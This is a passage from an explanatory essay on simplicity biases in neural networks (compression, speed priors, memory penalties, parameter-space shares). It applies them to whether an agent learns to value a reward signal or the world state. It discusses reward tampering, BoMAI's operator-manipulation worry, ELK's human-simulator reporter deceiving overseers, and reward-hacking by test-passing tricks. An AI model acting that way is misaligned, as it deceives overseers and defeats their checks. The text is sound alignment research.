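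They tested this objective on an algorithmic task that they had already solved by setting a network's weights by hand. The objective favoured this network, which had low complexity and generalised well. But standard training methods, starting from random weights, failed to find such a solution.

In this case the network could represent the short program and the objective favoured it, so the difficulty was in finding it. The evidence comes from one algorithmic task, and a better training method might succeed. Still, it shows that training can fail to produce the shortest available reward hypothesis even when it explicitly minimises a measure of length, which most training does not do.

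### When networks switch from one feature to another

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use the two-part cost to predict which feature of its input a network will rely on. For a model p and N training examples, the part of the expected cost that differs between models is

cost(p) = L(p) + N × D(p)

L(p) is the length of the model in bits. D(p) is the excess data cost, the average number of extra bits needed to encode each label because p's predictions differ from the true probabilities. The learner pays L(p) once, but D(p) for every example. A short, inaccurate model therefore wins when data are scarce, and a longer, more accurate one takes over when N is large enough. They meet at

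N = (difference in model length) / (difference in excess data cost per example)

To test this, Marty and colleagues trained small networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was 5 or more. Each image contained three kinds of clue:

- The shape of the digit determined the label, except that the researchers could flip a chosen share of the labels at random.
- The digit was red or green. Each image belonged to one of two groups, and the link between colour and label in one group was the reverse of the link in the other.
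- The last column of pixels could hold a *watermark*, a pattern of 32 black or white pixels. Each group had its own bank of patterns, so a network that had memorised the banks could tell which group an image came from.

In one experiment there were no watermarks or flipped labels, and three-quarters of the images came from the same group, so colour alone predicted the label correctly 75% of the time. Correcting the colour-based predictions would take about 0.81 bits per label, while those based on the digit's shape would need no correction. If the shape took 1,000 bits more to describe than the colour (a made-up figure), the switch from colour to shape would come after about 1,230 examples.

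In another experiment the two groups were the same size, so colour alone did not predict the label. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so that the digit's shape could predict only 85% of them correctly, and gave each group 50 watermarks. A network that memorised all 100 watermarks could identify the group, and the group and colour together determined the label, including the flipped ones. The formula predicts that a network will use the shape at moderate amounts of data and switch to the watermarks with more data.

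To test the prediction, Marty and colleagues estimated L(p) by *prequential coding*. They made training sets in which only one feature was informative, trained fresh networks on larger and larger samples, and plotted the loss on new examples. Their estimate of L(p) is the loss in excess of its final level, summed over all the examples. L(p) is small for a feature that a network learns from a few examples and large for one that takes thousands.

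They then trained networks on the full images at many sample sizes. To measure how much a network relied on a feature, they shuffled that feature among the test images and recorded the drop in accuracy. They placed a switch at the sample size where one feature's drop overtook the other's.

In both experiments the networks switched features close to where the formula predicted, but they did so gradually, whereas the ideal learner switches abruptly. The team repeated the comparison with different amounts of noise and different numbers of watermarks, and across all versions the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The networks switched to shape earlier when colour was less reliable, as the theory implies.

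This is the best quantitative support among these studies for treating a network as a compressor. But it measures length by how fast the same kind of network learns a feature in isolation, which may have little to do with the length of a program. For example, the hand-built solution of Shaw and colleagues was short by design, but prequential coding would give it an enormous L(p), because the excess loss keeps accumulating if a network never learns the solution. The high correlation shows that how fast a network learns each feature separately predicts which one it will use, not that it favours short programs.

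The test also used small networks, simple images and features that were easy to separate. Marty and colleagues expect the features in real tasks to interact and to each be only partly informative. A network may then blend several features instead of switching between them.

### How errors in the reward use up a head start

The watermark experiment resembles the choice between the reward hypotheses, with the digit as the state of the world and the recorded label as a signal that is wrong about that state 15% of the time. The network relied on the digit when it had little data, but with more data it learned whatever predicted the recorded label, including the wrong labels.

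The same formula shows how quickly this might happen to an agent with the box and the camera. The following figures are illustrative arithmetic, not measurements. Suppose that the world-state hypothesis has a head start of 100 bits, meaning that the signal hypothesis takes 100 bits more to describe. Suppose also that the camera occasionally misreads the box, and that allowing for these errors costs the world-state hypothesis an average of 0.01 bits per example. The signal hypothesis predicts the misread rewards correctly and pays nothing. The two costs are then equal after

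100 bits / 0.01 bits per example = 10,000 examples

Before any data arrive, a head start of 100 bits means odds of 2^100 to 1 against the signal hypothesis, or more than 10^30 to 1. After 10,000 examples the odds are even. After another 1,000, the signal hypothesis is ten bits ahead, which means odds of 1,024 to 1 in its favour.

The cost per example depends on how often the signal is wrong. In the simplest case there are only two possible rewards, and the world-state hypothesis treats errors as random events with a known frequency. The head start of 100 bits then lasts as follows:

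| Share of rewards that are wrong | Cost to the world-state hypothesis per example | Examples until the hypotheses are level | Errors among those examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | Never level | 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00018 bits | About 554,000 | About 6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0114 bits | About 8,800 | About 9 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.081 bits | About 1,240 | About 12 |

The last column changes much less than the others. A rare error is more surprising than a common one, so it shifts the odds further, and about ten errors are enough to overcome the head start in each case. Doubling the head start would roughly double the number of errors needed. The prior therefore determines which hypothesis is favoured when training contains few or no errors. In a long training run with an unreliable grader, even a very large head start for the world-state hypothesis might not last. If the signal hypothesis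 has the head start, errors only increase it.

An error counts as evidence only if the agent can tell that it occurred. If the agent sees the box only through the camera, a misread number looks like any other, and both hypotheses still fit. To notice the error, the agent needs other evidence of what the box shows. A language model solving mathematics problems might notice an error when it can check an answer itself and the grader marks a wrong answer as correct.

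The head start also has to be measured by the right kind of length. The digit experiment suggests that the relevant length is how much data a network needs to learn each hypothesis separately, and none of these studies measured that for a reward hypothesis. Researchers could apply the digit experiment's method by training some agents where only the box predicts reward and others where only the camera's reading does, then comparing how much excess loss each group accumulates.

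Errors don't always favour the signal hypothesis, because the world-state hypothesis can include exceptions. Suppose every error occurs when a card is in front of the camera, and adding "unless there is a card, in which case reward equals the number on the card" takes 60 bits. At 0.01 bits per example, the exception saves as many bits as it adds after 6,000 examples. The amended hypothesis then fits the data as well as the signal hypothesis does and is still 40 bits shorter, so more errors of the same kind never make the signal hypothesis the shorter one. If the errors have many unrelated causes, each needs its own exception, and the signal hypothesis becomes the shorter way to account for them all.

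## Speed priors and limits on memory

A program's length doesn't determine how long it runs. A few lines of code can search for the factors of a 500-digit number by trying every smaller number in turn, but they might not finish before the sun burns out. The universal prior gives this code the same weight as equally short code that finishes in a second. Schmidhuber pointed out in *The Speed Prior* (2002) that the universal prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute.

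A neural network has limited time to produce each answer, so a measure of simplicity that counts running time might describe trained networks better than length does. Such a measure might also distinguish between the two reward hypotheses, since the number on the box and the number the camera reads can take different amounts of computation.

### Adding the logarithm of the running time

A measure called *Kt*, which comes from the computer scientist Leonid Levin, adds the two costs together:

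Kt(x) = the smallest value of (length of p + log2 of p's running time), over all programs p that output x

Doubling a program's running time adds the same penalty as one extra bit of length. For example, a 30-bit program that takes 1,024 steps has a total penalty of 40 bits, while a 35-bit program that takes 16 steps has a penalty of 39, so the longer program ranks higher.

A later procedure called FAST illustrates what this sum measures. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* adapts it from a search method of Levin's and describes it as the most efficient way of computing everything. In phase i, FAST runs every program of length L ≤ i for 2^(i − L) steps. In phase 20, for example, each 10-bit program gets 1,024 steps and each 15-bit program gets 32. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before, and Kt(x), rounded up, is the number of the phase in which x first appears.

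Schmidhuber's speed prior gives phase i a probability of 2^(−i) and then chooses the program by coin flips. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* motivates this by postulating, as a guess about the universe, that the total probability of everything that takes longer than t to compute, even by the most efficient method, is inversely proportional to t. One prediction drawn from this is that radioactive decay only looks random and actually follows a short, fast program that nobody has found.

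An earlier search method mentioned in the same work, almost identical to sampling from the speed prior, found the weights of a neural network. On several toy problems the network generalised in a way "unmatchable by traditional neural network learning algorithms". But the search replaced gradient descent, so the preference for fast programs came from the search, and the result doesn't show that ordinary training has the same preference.

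In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) proposed a variant that gives a weight of 2^(−L) / t to a program of length L and running time t. They also showed that Schmidhuber's prior amounts to a weight of 2^(−2L) / t, up to a constant factor. Length counts twice in Schmidhuber's prior because a longer program finishes in a later phase and coin flips are less likely to produce it.

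| Prior | Weight of a program | Speed-up that makes up for 20 extra bits |
|---|---|---|
| Universal prior | 2^(−L) | No speed-up is enough |
| Filan and colleagues' speed prior | 2^(−L) / t | 2^20, about a million times |
| Schmidhuber's speed prior | 2^(−2L) / t | 2^40, about a trillion times |

Both speed priors therefore penalise time very weakly, and the original gives it less influence relative to length than the later version does.

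Both speed priors still predict well. Filan and colleagues prove that if a sequence follows a deterministic rule that a computer can run in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the sequence's length), the number of prediction errors grows only with the logarithm of that length. Although both priors favour fast explanations, neither can itself be computed in polynomial time for every sequence.

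### Shared work and the linear alternative

Either speed prior multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of their running times. Let S and W again be the world models built on the signal hypothesis and the world-state hypothesis. They share a model of cities, power grids and cameras, which takes up nearly all of their running time. Suppose the shared part takes a million steps and S needs 1,000 steps more than W. The ratio is then 1.001, so the odds change by a tenth of a percent, or about 0.0014 bits.

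The part that S and W share cancels when we compare their program lengths, however large it is, but not when we compare the logarithms of their running times. There, a large shared part makes the difference between S and W negligible. Offsetting a 20-bit advantage in length would take a millionfold difference in speed, which two models with so much work in common can hardly have. Length, along with the arbitrary choice of reference machine, therefore still determines which model has the higher prior probability.

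A longer history usually leaves the odds between S and W unchanged. If S takes 0.1% longer than W for every observation, it also takes 0.1% longer over a billion observations. Filan and colleagues prove that a slow program's contribution vanishes when its running time grows faster than a rival's. That could happen if one hypothesis made the agent reread its whole history before each prediction and the other did not. Their total times over n observations might then grow as n² and n, and after a million observations the odds would have shifted by about 20 bits against the slower hypothesis.

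If the penalty is instead linear in time, so that a program's weight is 2^(−L − λt), each step adds λ bits. The million shared steps then add the same amount to both hypotheses and cancel. If λ is 0.01, the extra 1,000 steps add 10 bits to S's penalty, which gives odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of W. If λ is 0.0001, they add a tenth of a bit. The strength of the preference therefore depends on λ, which someone has to choose.

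### Which number comes first

An agent that plans has to predict future rewards. If its world model runs forwards, from causes to effects, it computes the state of the world, then the number on the box, the light reaching the camera, the image, and the number that the software extracts. The calculation of reward can stop at the number on the box under the world-state hypothesis, but has to continue through the remaining stages under the signal hypothesis.

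A network that estimates the current reward works in the opposite direction, starting with the camera's image and reading the digits in it. Under the signal hypothesis, those digits are the reward. Under the world-state hypothesis, the network also has to determine whether the digits are on the display or on a card and, if they are on a card, estimate what the box is showing behind it.

With invented running times, the two directions compare as follows:

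| | Steps for W | Steps for S | Odds from a logarithmic penalty | Odds from a linear penalty of 0.01 bits per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting forwards from the world | 10,000 | 12,000 | 1.2 to 1 for W | About a million to 1 for W |
| Starting from the camera's image | 2,000 | 500 | 4 to 1 for S | About 33,000 to 1 for S |

So "networks prefer fast functions" doesn't by itself favour either hypothesis. It favours whichever number the network reaches first.

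The saving in the forward direction also requires the model to be able to stop at the box. Many agents have to predict their next observation as well as their next reward. If the observation includes the camera's image, the model must simulate the optics anyway, and looking up either number afterwards takes about the same amount of computation. The saving from skipping the check for a card is harder to eliminate. If the view is clear throughout training, the check never changes the answer, so it only adds to the time penalty.

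### A prior that penalises memory

Designers can also choose a penalty so that an agent adopts a particular reward hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues do this in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* with a design called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence).

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn a reward of 0. BoMAI acts only to increase its rewards in the current episode. Seizing power in the outside world therefore gains it nothing, because the episode's rewards are all fixed before its actions can affect anything outside the room.

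This reasoning has a gap because, as Cohen and colleagues note, the rewards are stored in a computer's memory and can be altered. The agent could suppose that its reward is whatever number the computer has stored (its signal hypothesis) or that its reward is the number the operator gave (its world-state hypothesis). Both explanations fit as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. An agent that believed the signal hypothesis could trick the operator into starting a process, after the operator leaves the room, that alters the memory cell.

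Cohen and colleagues deal with the gap through the prior. Each of BoMAI's world models is a program with two modes. Between episodes it can use unlimited memory. During an episode, when it has to predict observations and rewards, it can use only a fixed number of memory cells, ℓ. Its prior weight is proportional to

β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1

Each cell adds a penalty of one bit when β is 1/2 and ten bits when β is 1/1,024. There is no penalty for running time or for memory used between episodes.

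A model in which tampering tonight changes today's reward has to output that reward during today's episode, so it must work out, within its limited memory, what the operator will do after leaving and what will happen to the memory cell. A model in which reward equals the operator's number only has to keep track of the room during the episode. It can leave the rest of the world frozen and update it between episodes, when memory use is not penalised. If simulating the outside world took 200 extra cells of memory (an invented number), with β at 1/2 the prior odds against the tampering model would be 2^200 to 1.

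Cohen and colleagues call a world model *benign* if the reward it predicts tracks some feature of the real world that the agent's actions in an episode cannot influence through events outside the room. Their safety result about such models depends on the Space Requirements Assumption, under which any non-benign model that predicts almost perfectly what follows from the agent's own behaviour needs more memory during an episode than a perfectly accurate model of the true environment does.

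Given that assumption, the theorem states that

the probability that BoMAI's leading world model is benign from some episode onwards → 1, as β → 0

In the proof, the leading model eventually becomes, with probability 1, arbitrarily accurate about the consequences of what BoMAI actually does. If β is small enough, the leading model also very probably ends up using no more memory than the true environment's model. By the assumption, an accurate model that isn't benign would need more memory than that, so the leading model must be benign.

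The argument depends heavily on this assumption, which Cohen and colleagues support with an intuition rather than a proof: modelling the room and the outside world takes more space than modelling the room alone. They also found that, among agents scoring above the median on a public reinforcement learning leaderboard, memory use rose with the size of the environment. They present this only as a sign that researchers could test the assumption. The finding falls well short of showing that every accurate, dangerous model is larger than the true one.

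The theorem is also about the long run and gives no time by which the leading model becomes benign, so BoMAI might act on a dangerous model before then. A very small β could make the wait longer, because it gives small, inaccurate models more prior weight, which takes more data to overcome.

The prior rules out reward that depends on the outside consequences of the agent's actions, but it does not favour the world-state hypothesis in general. "Reward equals the number in memory at the moment the operator types it" is a hypothesis about the signal, yet it is benign, because nothing that happens after the door opens can change that number. Ruling out outside consequences would make the design useless for an agent whose job is to raise the number on the magic box. That number measures how well the whole world is going, and BoMAI's actions cannot affect the world until after it has received its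 rewards.

### Translating a model's knowledge or simulating an observer

A closely related problem arises when people want to ask an AI system questions instead of rewarding it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes this problem. In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, takes in video and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. A second part, the reporter, can read the predictor's internal variables and has to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

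People train the reporter on cases they can judge with confidence from the video. Two kinds of reporter would then do equally well:

- The *direct translator* finds the predictor's own variables for the diamond's location and puts them into human terms.
- The *human simulator* takes the predicted video and works out what a person who watched it would believe.

They give different answers when a thief fools the camera so well that no viewer could tell. The direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. The direct translator resembles the world-state hypothesis, and the human simulator resembles a version of the signal hypothesis with an observer's conclusions added.

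Speed looks like a promising way to separate the translator from the simulator. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, so the translator only needs to look it up. The simulator has to reconstruct a person's whole chain of reasoning to answer even one question. Christiano and colleagues consider adding a penalty to the training objective proportional to the reporter's running time. Because this penalty is linear, it avoids the weakness of a logarithmic one.

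They then look for a case in which it fails. They count a training strategy as a solution only if nobody can describe a plausible situation that defeats it. In their counterexample, the predictor represents the world as an enormous number of tiny parts. If it had 10^13 variables, finding out whether there is a diamond in the room might mean checking a great many of them. Human reasoning stays the same size however large the predictor grows, so at some point simulating the person becomes faster than checking the variables.

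An appendix makes the comparison more exact using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The predictor tracks every cell. People in this world see only the total number of live cells in each large block, and they think in terms of objects that move about. To find an object, the translator must match every cell of the object's pattern, so the translator's running time grows in proportion to the pattern's size. Christiano and colleagues assume that people's observations get coarser as objects get larger, so the simulator's running time grows more slowly. If the translator took n steps for a pattern of n cells and the simulator took 100 × √n (made-up figures), they would be equally fast at 10,000 cells, and the simulator would be ten times faster at a million.

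The simulator might lose this advantage if some training questions required very hard reasoning in human terms, such as decoding an encrypted message. But the translator could fail at that too, and then the question would not distinguish them. Christiano and colleagues regard this counterexample as much less discouraging than their others, and leave open whether someone could build a data set in which translation is reliably faster.

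A more elaborate proposal penalizes the reporter for all the computation the predictor needs to produce the variables the reporter reads, as well as for the reporter's own computation. In the forward-running model of the box described earlier, the predictor computes what happened to the diamond before it computes what the camera will show. The translator can therefore stop early, while the simulator needs the finished video, because it might contain a clue such as a fake screen that tears an hour after the theft.

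But what a person will believe can be settled before what is true. Suppose the thief first tampers with the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the tampering is complete, viewers are certain to think the diamond is safe, although the theft is still undecided. A reporter can finish sooner if it stops once it has established either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is.

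The same reversal can happen with the box. If someone tapes a card reading 0.9 over the camera's lens at noon, a world model can predict immediately what the camera will read at three o'clock, but it has to simulate three more hours of the world to predict what the box will show. The signal then takes much less computation to predict than the state, even though at any given moment the box comes before the camera in the chain of causes. This shortcut would save time on each card that appeared in training, but an agent trained without cards would gain nothing from it, so a speed penalty would not favour learning it.

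Christiano and colleagues also suggest comparing the reporter's answers across many inputs. A simulator that mentions tampering only when a person could detect it might describe two nearly identical break-ins differently. To stay consistent, it would have to take other inputs into account as well, which could make honesty the policy that needs the least computation. However, they suspect that some way of cheating always exists, and that the computation it needs might not grow with the size of the predictor. If so, cheating would take less computation than translating once the predictor is large enough.

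The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, on proposals for eliciting latent knowledge, describe another way for the reporter to cheat with little computation. The reporter can use the predictor's internal state as a random seed to pick one possible world that fits what a person would see, then answer as if that world were real. This strategy is much simpler and faster than translating the predictor's state whenever simulating a person is.

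These arguments all concern idealised reporters. They show that a speed penalty can fail, but not how often it would. Christiano and colleagues still think penalties on computation give direct translation a meaningful advantage, though not enough to solve the problem alone.

### Depth in a network that always takes the same time

Most of these arguments assume that a quicker function finishes earlier, which isn't true in an ordinary transformer. Every input passes through the same layers, so for inputs of a given length, a *forward pass* (one run from input to output) takes the same amount of arithmetic whatever function the weights compute. Christiano and colleagues note that their time penalty works only if the reporter's weights control how long it runs, and in a plain forward pass they don't.

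Such a network instead has a limit on *serial depth*, the number of steps that must happen in sequence. Each layer can do many computations in parallel, but it can use only what earlier layers have produced. This limit excludes functions that need too many sequential steps and does not affect the relative weight of the rest, whereas a speed prior gradually lowers a function's weight as its running time grows.

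Suppose a network needs six layers to read the digits in the camera's image and four more to check for a card and infer what the box shows. An eight-layer network could then compute only the signal. A twelve-layer network could compute either number, so the depth limit would no longer rule either out. In practice the limit might still matter at twelve layers, because the network also has to pick an action. If that took five layers after the reward estimate, the network would have enough layers to use the signal but not the number on the box.

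Counting layers this way is risky because a network may need fewer sequential steps than the obvious method. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) studied finite-state automata, simple machines that read symbols one at a time and update an internal state after each. For example, a light switch is either on or off, and each press changes its state. The obvious way to find the state after 1,000 presses is to make 1,000 updates in a row. A shortcut is to count the presses all at once and check whether the total is even.

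A transformer can use shortcuts of this kind to replace T sequential updates with far fewer than T layers. The study proved that such shortcuts are very common and that for some automata the number of layers doesn't have to grow with the length of the input. In its experiments, gradient-based training found these shortcuts. The tasks were artificial and had nothing to do with reward, but the result undermines any estimate of depth based on counting steps in a causal chain.

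In the box and camera example, the software always outputs the number on the box while the view is clear, so a network can predict the reward without simulating the steps from display to lens to software. A network that predicts forwards can calculate the box's number and use it as the reward. If a card then appeared, this network would go on predicting the box's number, as the world-state hypothesis does. A network that starts from the image can read the digits and use those as the reward, so if a card appeared, it would behave according to the signal hypothesis. Both networks skip the steps between the two numbers and use the one they reach first. This is an inference from the general result, and a trained agent might do neither.

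Some designs make computing time variable again. A language model using *chain of thought* writes out its reasoning before answering, running a new forward pass for each token, or fragment of text. Each pass can build on the text so far, so a longer chain allows more steps in sequence. A looped model gets a similar effect by sending its internal state through the same layers repeatedly. With either design, an eight-layer network could read the digits first and check for a card afterwards.

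Variable time also lets a developer penalise longer reasoning. Suppose the developer subtracts 0.0001 from the reward for each token of reasoning. This penalty is linear, but it applies to the reward rather than to a prior probability. A 400-token check for a card lowers the reward by 0.04 each time, and in training with a clear view the check never raises the reward to make up for this. Reasoning about how the camera works wouldn't raise it there either, so the penalty discourages both.

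The penalty more clearly favours satisfying the reward signal over solving the problem when a grader accepts bad answers that are shorter to produce. If a genuine solution to a programming problem takes 2,000 tokens of reasoning and a trick that only passes the tests takes 300, the trick earns 0.17 more reward. The penalty applies only to text, so it doesn't discourage calculation that the network can fit inside a single forward pass.

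## How much of parameter space computes each function

Program length and running time measure a function's simplicity without reference to the network that computes it. Another measure starts from the network's weights. Each setting of the weights makes the network compute some function, and Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, call the mapping from settings to functions the *parameter-function map*. Many settings can give the same function. For example, many networks are built from ReLUs, units that leave a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Doubling the weights going into a ReLU and halving the weights coming out of it doesn't change the function the network computes.

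P(f) is the probability that randomly drawn weights compute the function f. It measures f's share of *parameter space*, the space of all possible weight settings. If training worked like picking at random among the settings that fit the data, it would usually produce functions with large shares, and P(f) would be the network's prior.

Two weights are enough to show this for the box and the camera. Suppose that each number can only be 0 or 1 and that a network receives both. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results, and predicts a reward of 1 if the sum is above zero and 0 otherwise. If both weights come independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, the possible functions have these shares:

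| When the network predicts a reward of 1 | Weights that produce this | Share of parameter space |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Both negative | 1/4 |
| When either number is 1 | Both positive | 1/4 |
| When the box shows 1 (world-state hypothesis) | Box positive, camera negative but smaller in size | 1/8 |
| When the camera reads 1 (signal hypothesis) | Camera positive, box negative but smaller in size | 1/8 |
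| Only when the box shows 1 and the camera reads 0 | Box positive, camera negative and larger in size | 1/8 |
| Only when the camera reads 1 and the box shows 0 | Camera positive, box negative and larger in size | 1/8 |

When the view is clear, the two numbers always match. The network has to predict 0 when both are 0, which it does with any weights, and 1 when both are 1, which it does with half of the weight settings. Among the settings that meet both requirements, half predict a reward when either number is 1. This rule, which matches neither hypothesis, is the most likely result. A quarter follow the world-state hypothesis and a quarter follow the signal hypothesis. These two shares are equal because swapping the weights turns one hypothesis into the other.

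### An exponential preference for simple functions

Larger networks can compute far too many functions to list, but a general result limits how probable a complex one can be. Valle Pérez and colleagues adapted it from earlier work on maps of many kinds, including the map from an RNA molecule's sequence to its folded shape:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a K̃(f) + b)

Here K̃(f) is a computable approximation to the Kolmogorov complexity of f, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on f. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the upper bound on P(f). The bound applies when the map is simple and sends many inputs to the same output. The parameter-function map qualifies, since a short program can run a given network architecture with any set of weights.

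The formula gives only an upper bound on a function's probability, so a simple function can still be improbable. It also doesn't prove that some functions are more probable than others, only that if some are much more probable, those functions will be simple.

To find out whether such a preference exists, Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled random weights for a network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two layers of 40 ReLUs and a single output of 0 or 1. Seven inputs have 128 possible combinations, so each function can be written as a string of 128 bits, and there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions. Some functions turned up repeatedly, whereas if all were equally likely, even ten billion random networks would almost certainly never produce the same function twice. The curve of the functions' frequencies suggested that P(f) varies by about 39 orders of magnitude, and drawing the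 weights from a different distribution hardly changed the curve.

The researchers estimated complexity with a Lempel-Ziv measure, which counts the new patterns that appear along the 128-bit string. File compression programs use the same idea. All the high-probability functions had low complexity by this measure. The size of the smallest logical formula for a function also correlated with its probability, although the different measures did not always capture the same regularities.

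### Making the preference weaker

These results do not show that the preference for simple functions explains why trained networks work well on new data, because some other property of the networks could be responsible. A better test changes the preference and keeps the rest of the network the same. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) did this in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* with units that use tanh, a smooth function that maps any number to between −1 and 1. When the initial weights of such a network vary widely enough, the network enters a *chaotic regime*, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer and similar inputs can produce unrelated outputs.

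The networks had seven inputs and ten layers of 40 units, and their weights were drawn from normal distributions with standard deviations from 1 to 8. The bias towards simple functions weakened as the standard deviation increased, but even at 8 the simplest functions were about 10^25 times more likely than the average function.

They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set perfectly, and picking one of them at random does no better than chance on the test. Networks whose initial weights had a standard deviation of 1 did much better than those with a standard deviation of 8 when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

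Even this large preference was too weak because there are so many complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If P(f) falls as 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. Mingard and colleagues found nearly this pattern at a standard deviation of 1. If P(f) fell only as 2^(−K/2), each function with 20 more bits of complexity would be about 1,000 times less likely, but there would be about a million times as many of them, so as a group they would be about 1,000 times more likely.

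So the odds between two of an agent's reward hypotheses don't show how likely either one is. The signal hypothesis might be 1,000 times likelier than the world-state hypothesis, while the more complicated rules that also fit the training data are, taken together, likelier than either.

The team also predicted the complexity of the functions that gradient descent would find. They multiplied the probability that a random network computes a function of complexity K by the probability that the best-fitting functions of that complexity would match all the training examples. The product captured the main trends across several targets and training set sizes.

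On MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's small photographs, trained tanh networks also made more errors when the initial weights varied more or the network had more layers. On MNIST, random networks with more variable weights labelled the images in more complex ways. Replacing a quarter or half of the labels with wrong ones made the target more complex and narrowed the gap in errors between the networks. These systems were too large to compute the full prediction, so they can be compared with the seven-input case only by analogy. Mingard and colleagues found no way to make the preference for simplicity much stronger than usual, so they tested only the effect of weakening it.

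### What the complexity measure picks up

A string of 128 zeros compresses well, as does one with only a few ones. A bias towards functions whose outputs form such strings would therefore look like a bias towards simplicity. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) proved in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* that the simplest networks have this bias towards functions that give the same output for almost every input.

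Their theorem covers a network like the one with two weights, but with n inputs. If t is the number of input combinations for which the network outputs 1, then

P(t) = 2^(−n), for every t from 0 to 2^n − 1

In the two-weight example, t can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and each value has a share of 1/4. The proof fixes the sizes of the weights and then chooses their signs. The 2^n possible choices of signs are equally likely, and each gives a different t.

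With seven inputs, the function that always outputs 0 has probability 1/128. The seven functions with a single 1 share another 1/128, so each gets 1/896 on average. The functions with 64 ones also share 1/128, but there are many more of them, so each gets far less on average. The theorem therefore implies a bias towards lopsided functions, though it covers only how many 1s a function outputs, not how they are arranged. Mingard and colleagues also proved that adding ReLU layers strengthens this bias in infinitely wide networks.

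Even among functions with the same number of ones, some were much more likely than others, and the more likely ones tended to be simpler. This extra preference for simplicity was weaker when the weights were drawn from a uniform distribution than from a bell curve.

A preference for lopsided functions does not separate the two reward hypotheses in the small example, since each predicts a reward for two of the four combinations. It favours the rule "when either number is 1", which predicts a reward for three. The Lempel-Ziv measure also depends on the order in which the inputs are listed. With seven inputs in numerical order, a function that copies the first input produces 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, while a function that copies the last produces alternating zeros and ones. These strings can get different scores, but by symmetry random weights are equally likely to compute either function.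 A difference of a few bits in this measure is therefore a poor guide to which hypothesis a network would favour.

The preference also depends on the network's design. *Neural Redshift* (2024) measured it in three ways: how quickly the output varies as the input changes, the order of the polynomials needed to describe the output, and how well the whole mapping compresses. Common components produce the preference, including ReLUs, residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and layer normalisation (which rescales the numbers inside the network). ReLU networks kept it at any depth and any size of weights. The researchers could adjust it by using other units, and avoid it entirely by encoding the function in the weights differently. Random transformers also produced simple sequences, as Goldblum and colleagues had found with GPT-2, but the strength of the effect changed with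 the design. A claim that networks favour the simpler reward hypothesis therefore has to specify the kind of network.

### Whether gradient descent follows the same odds

All of this concerns weights drawn at random, whereas stochastic gradient descent (SGD) adjusts the weights step by step, using a few examples at a time. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues compared the two in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). They trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network on the same data, from different starting weights. They identified each trained network's function by the labels it gave to a set of test examples, and counted how often each function appeared. They then estimated how often the same functions would appear among randomly sampled networks that fit the training data.

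The two sets of probabilities agreed closely for several kinds of network, on images, film reviews and other data, and for several variants of gradient descent. The functions that training found came from a tiny group that random sampling also strongly favoured. The researchers concluded that the parameter-function map mainly determines which functions training finds, and that the details of training make smaller differences. But they estimated the random-sampling probabilities with Gaussian processes, which match a neural network exactly only when its layers are infinitely wide.

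The two-weight network shows how training can depart from random sampling. When both inputs are 0, the weights don't affect the sum, so only examples in which both are 1 change the weights, and these raise both weights by the same amount. With very small steps and the same random starting weights as before, the outcomes are:

| | Reward when either number is 1 | World-state hypothesis | Signal hypothesis |
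|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights that fit the data | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Gradient descent that stops as soon as it fits the data | 25% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Gradient descent that continues for a long time | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Stopping early leaves many networks with one positive and one negative weight. Under a standard training loss, which keeps falling as the sum rises, further training eventually makes both weights positive. The two reward hypotheses remain equally likely throughout training, but their probability relative to the third rule depends on how long training lasts. In their main comparison, Mingard and colleagues stopped training once a network had labelled every training example correctly.

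A more direct comparison is to draw random weights until some fit the training data, a method called *guess and check*. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) found in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* that it reached about the same test accuracy as SGD when there were few training examples. It soon becomes impractical with more, because a function that guesses at random between two classes has a 1 in 65,536 chance of labelling 16 examples correctly, and each further example halves that chance.

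Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced much of this agreement to a poor choice of starting weights. The weights ranged from −1 to 1, which made the networks' outputs so large that training almost stopped once the networks classified the training examples correctly. They trained 2,000 networks on 16 images of handwritten zeros and sevens. With those starting weights, SGD reached an average test accuracy of 83.6% and guess and check reached 82.8%. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess and check hardly changed, because rescaling a layer does not change the label a network assigns.

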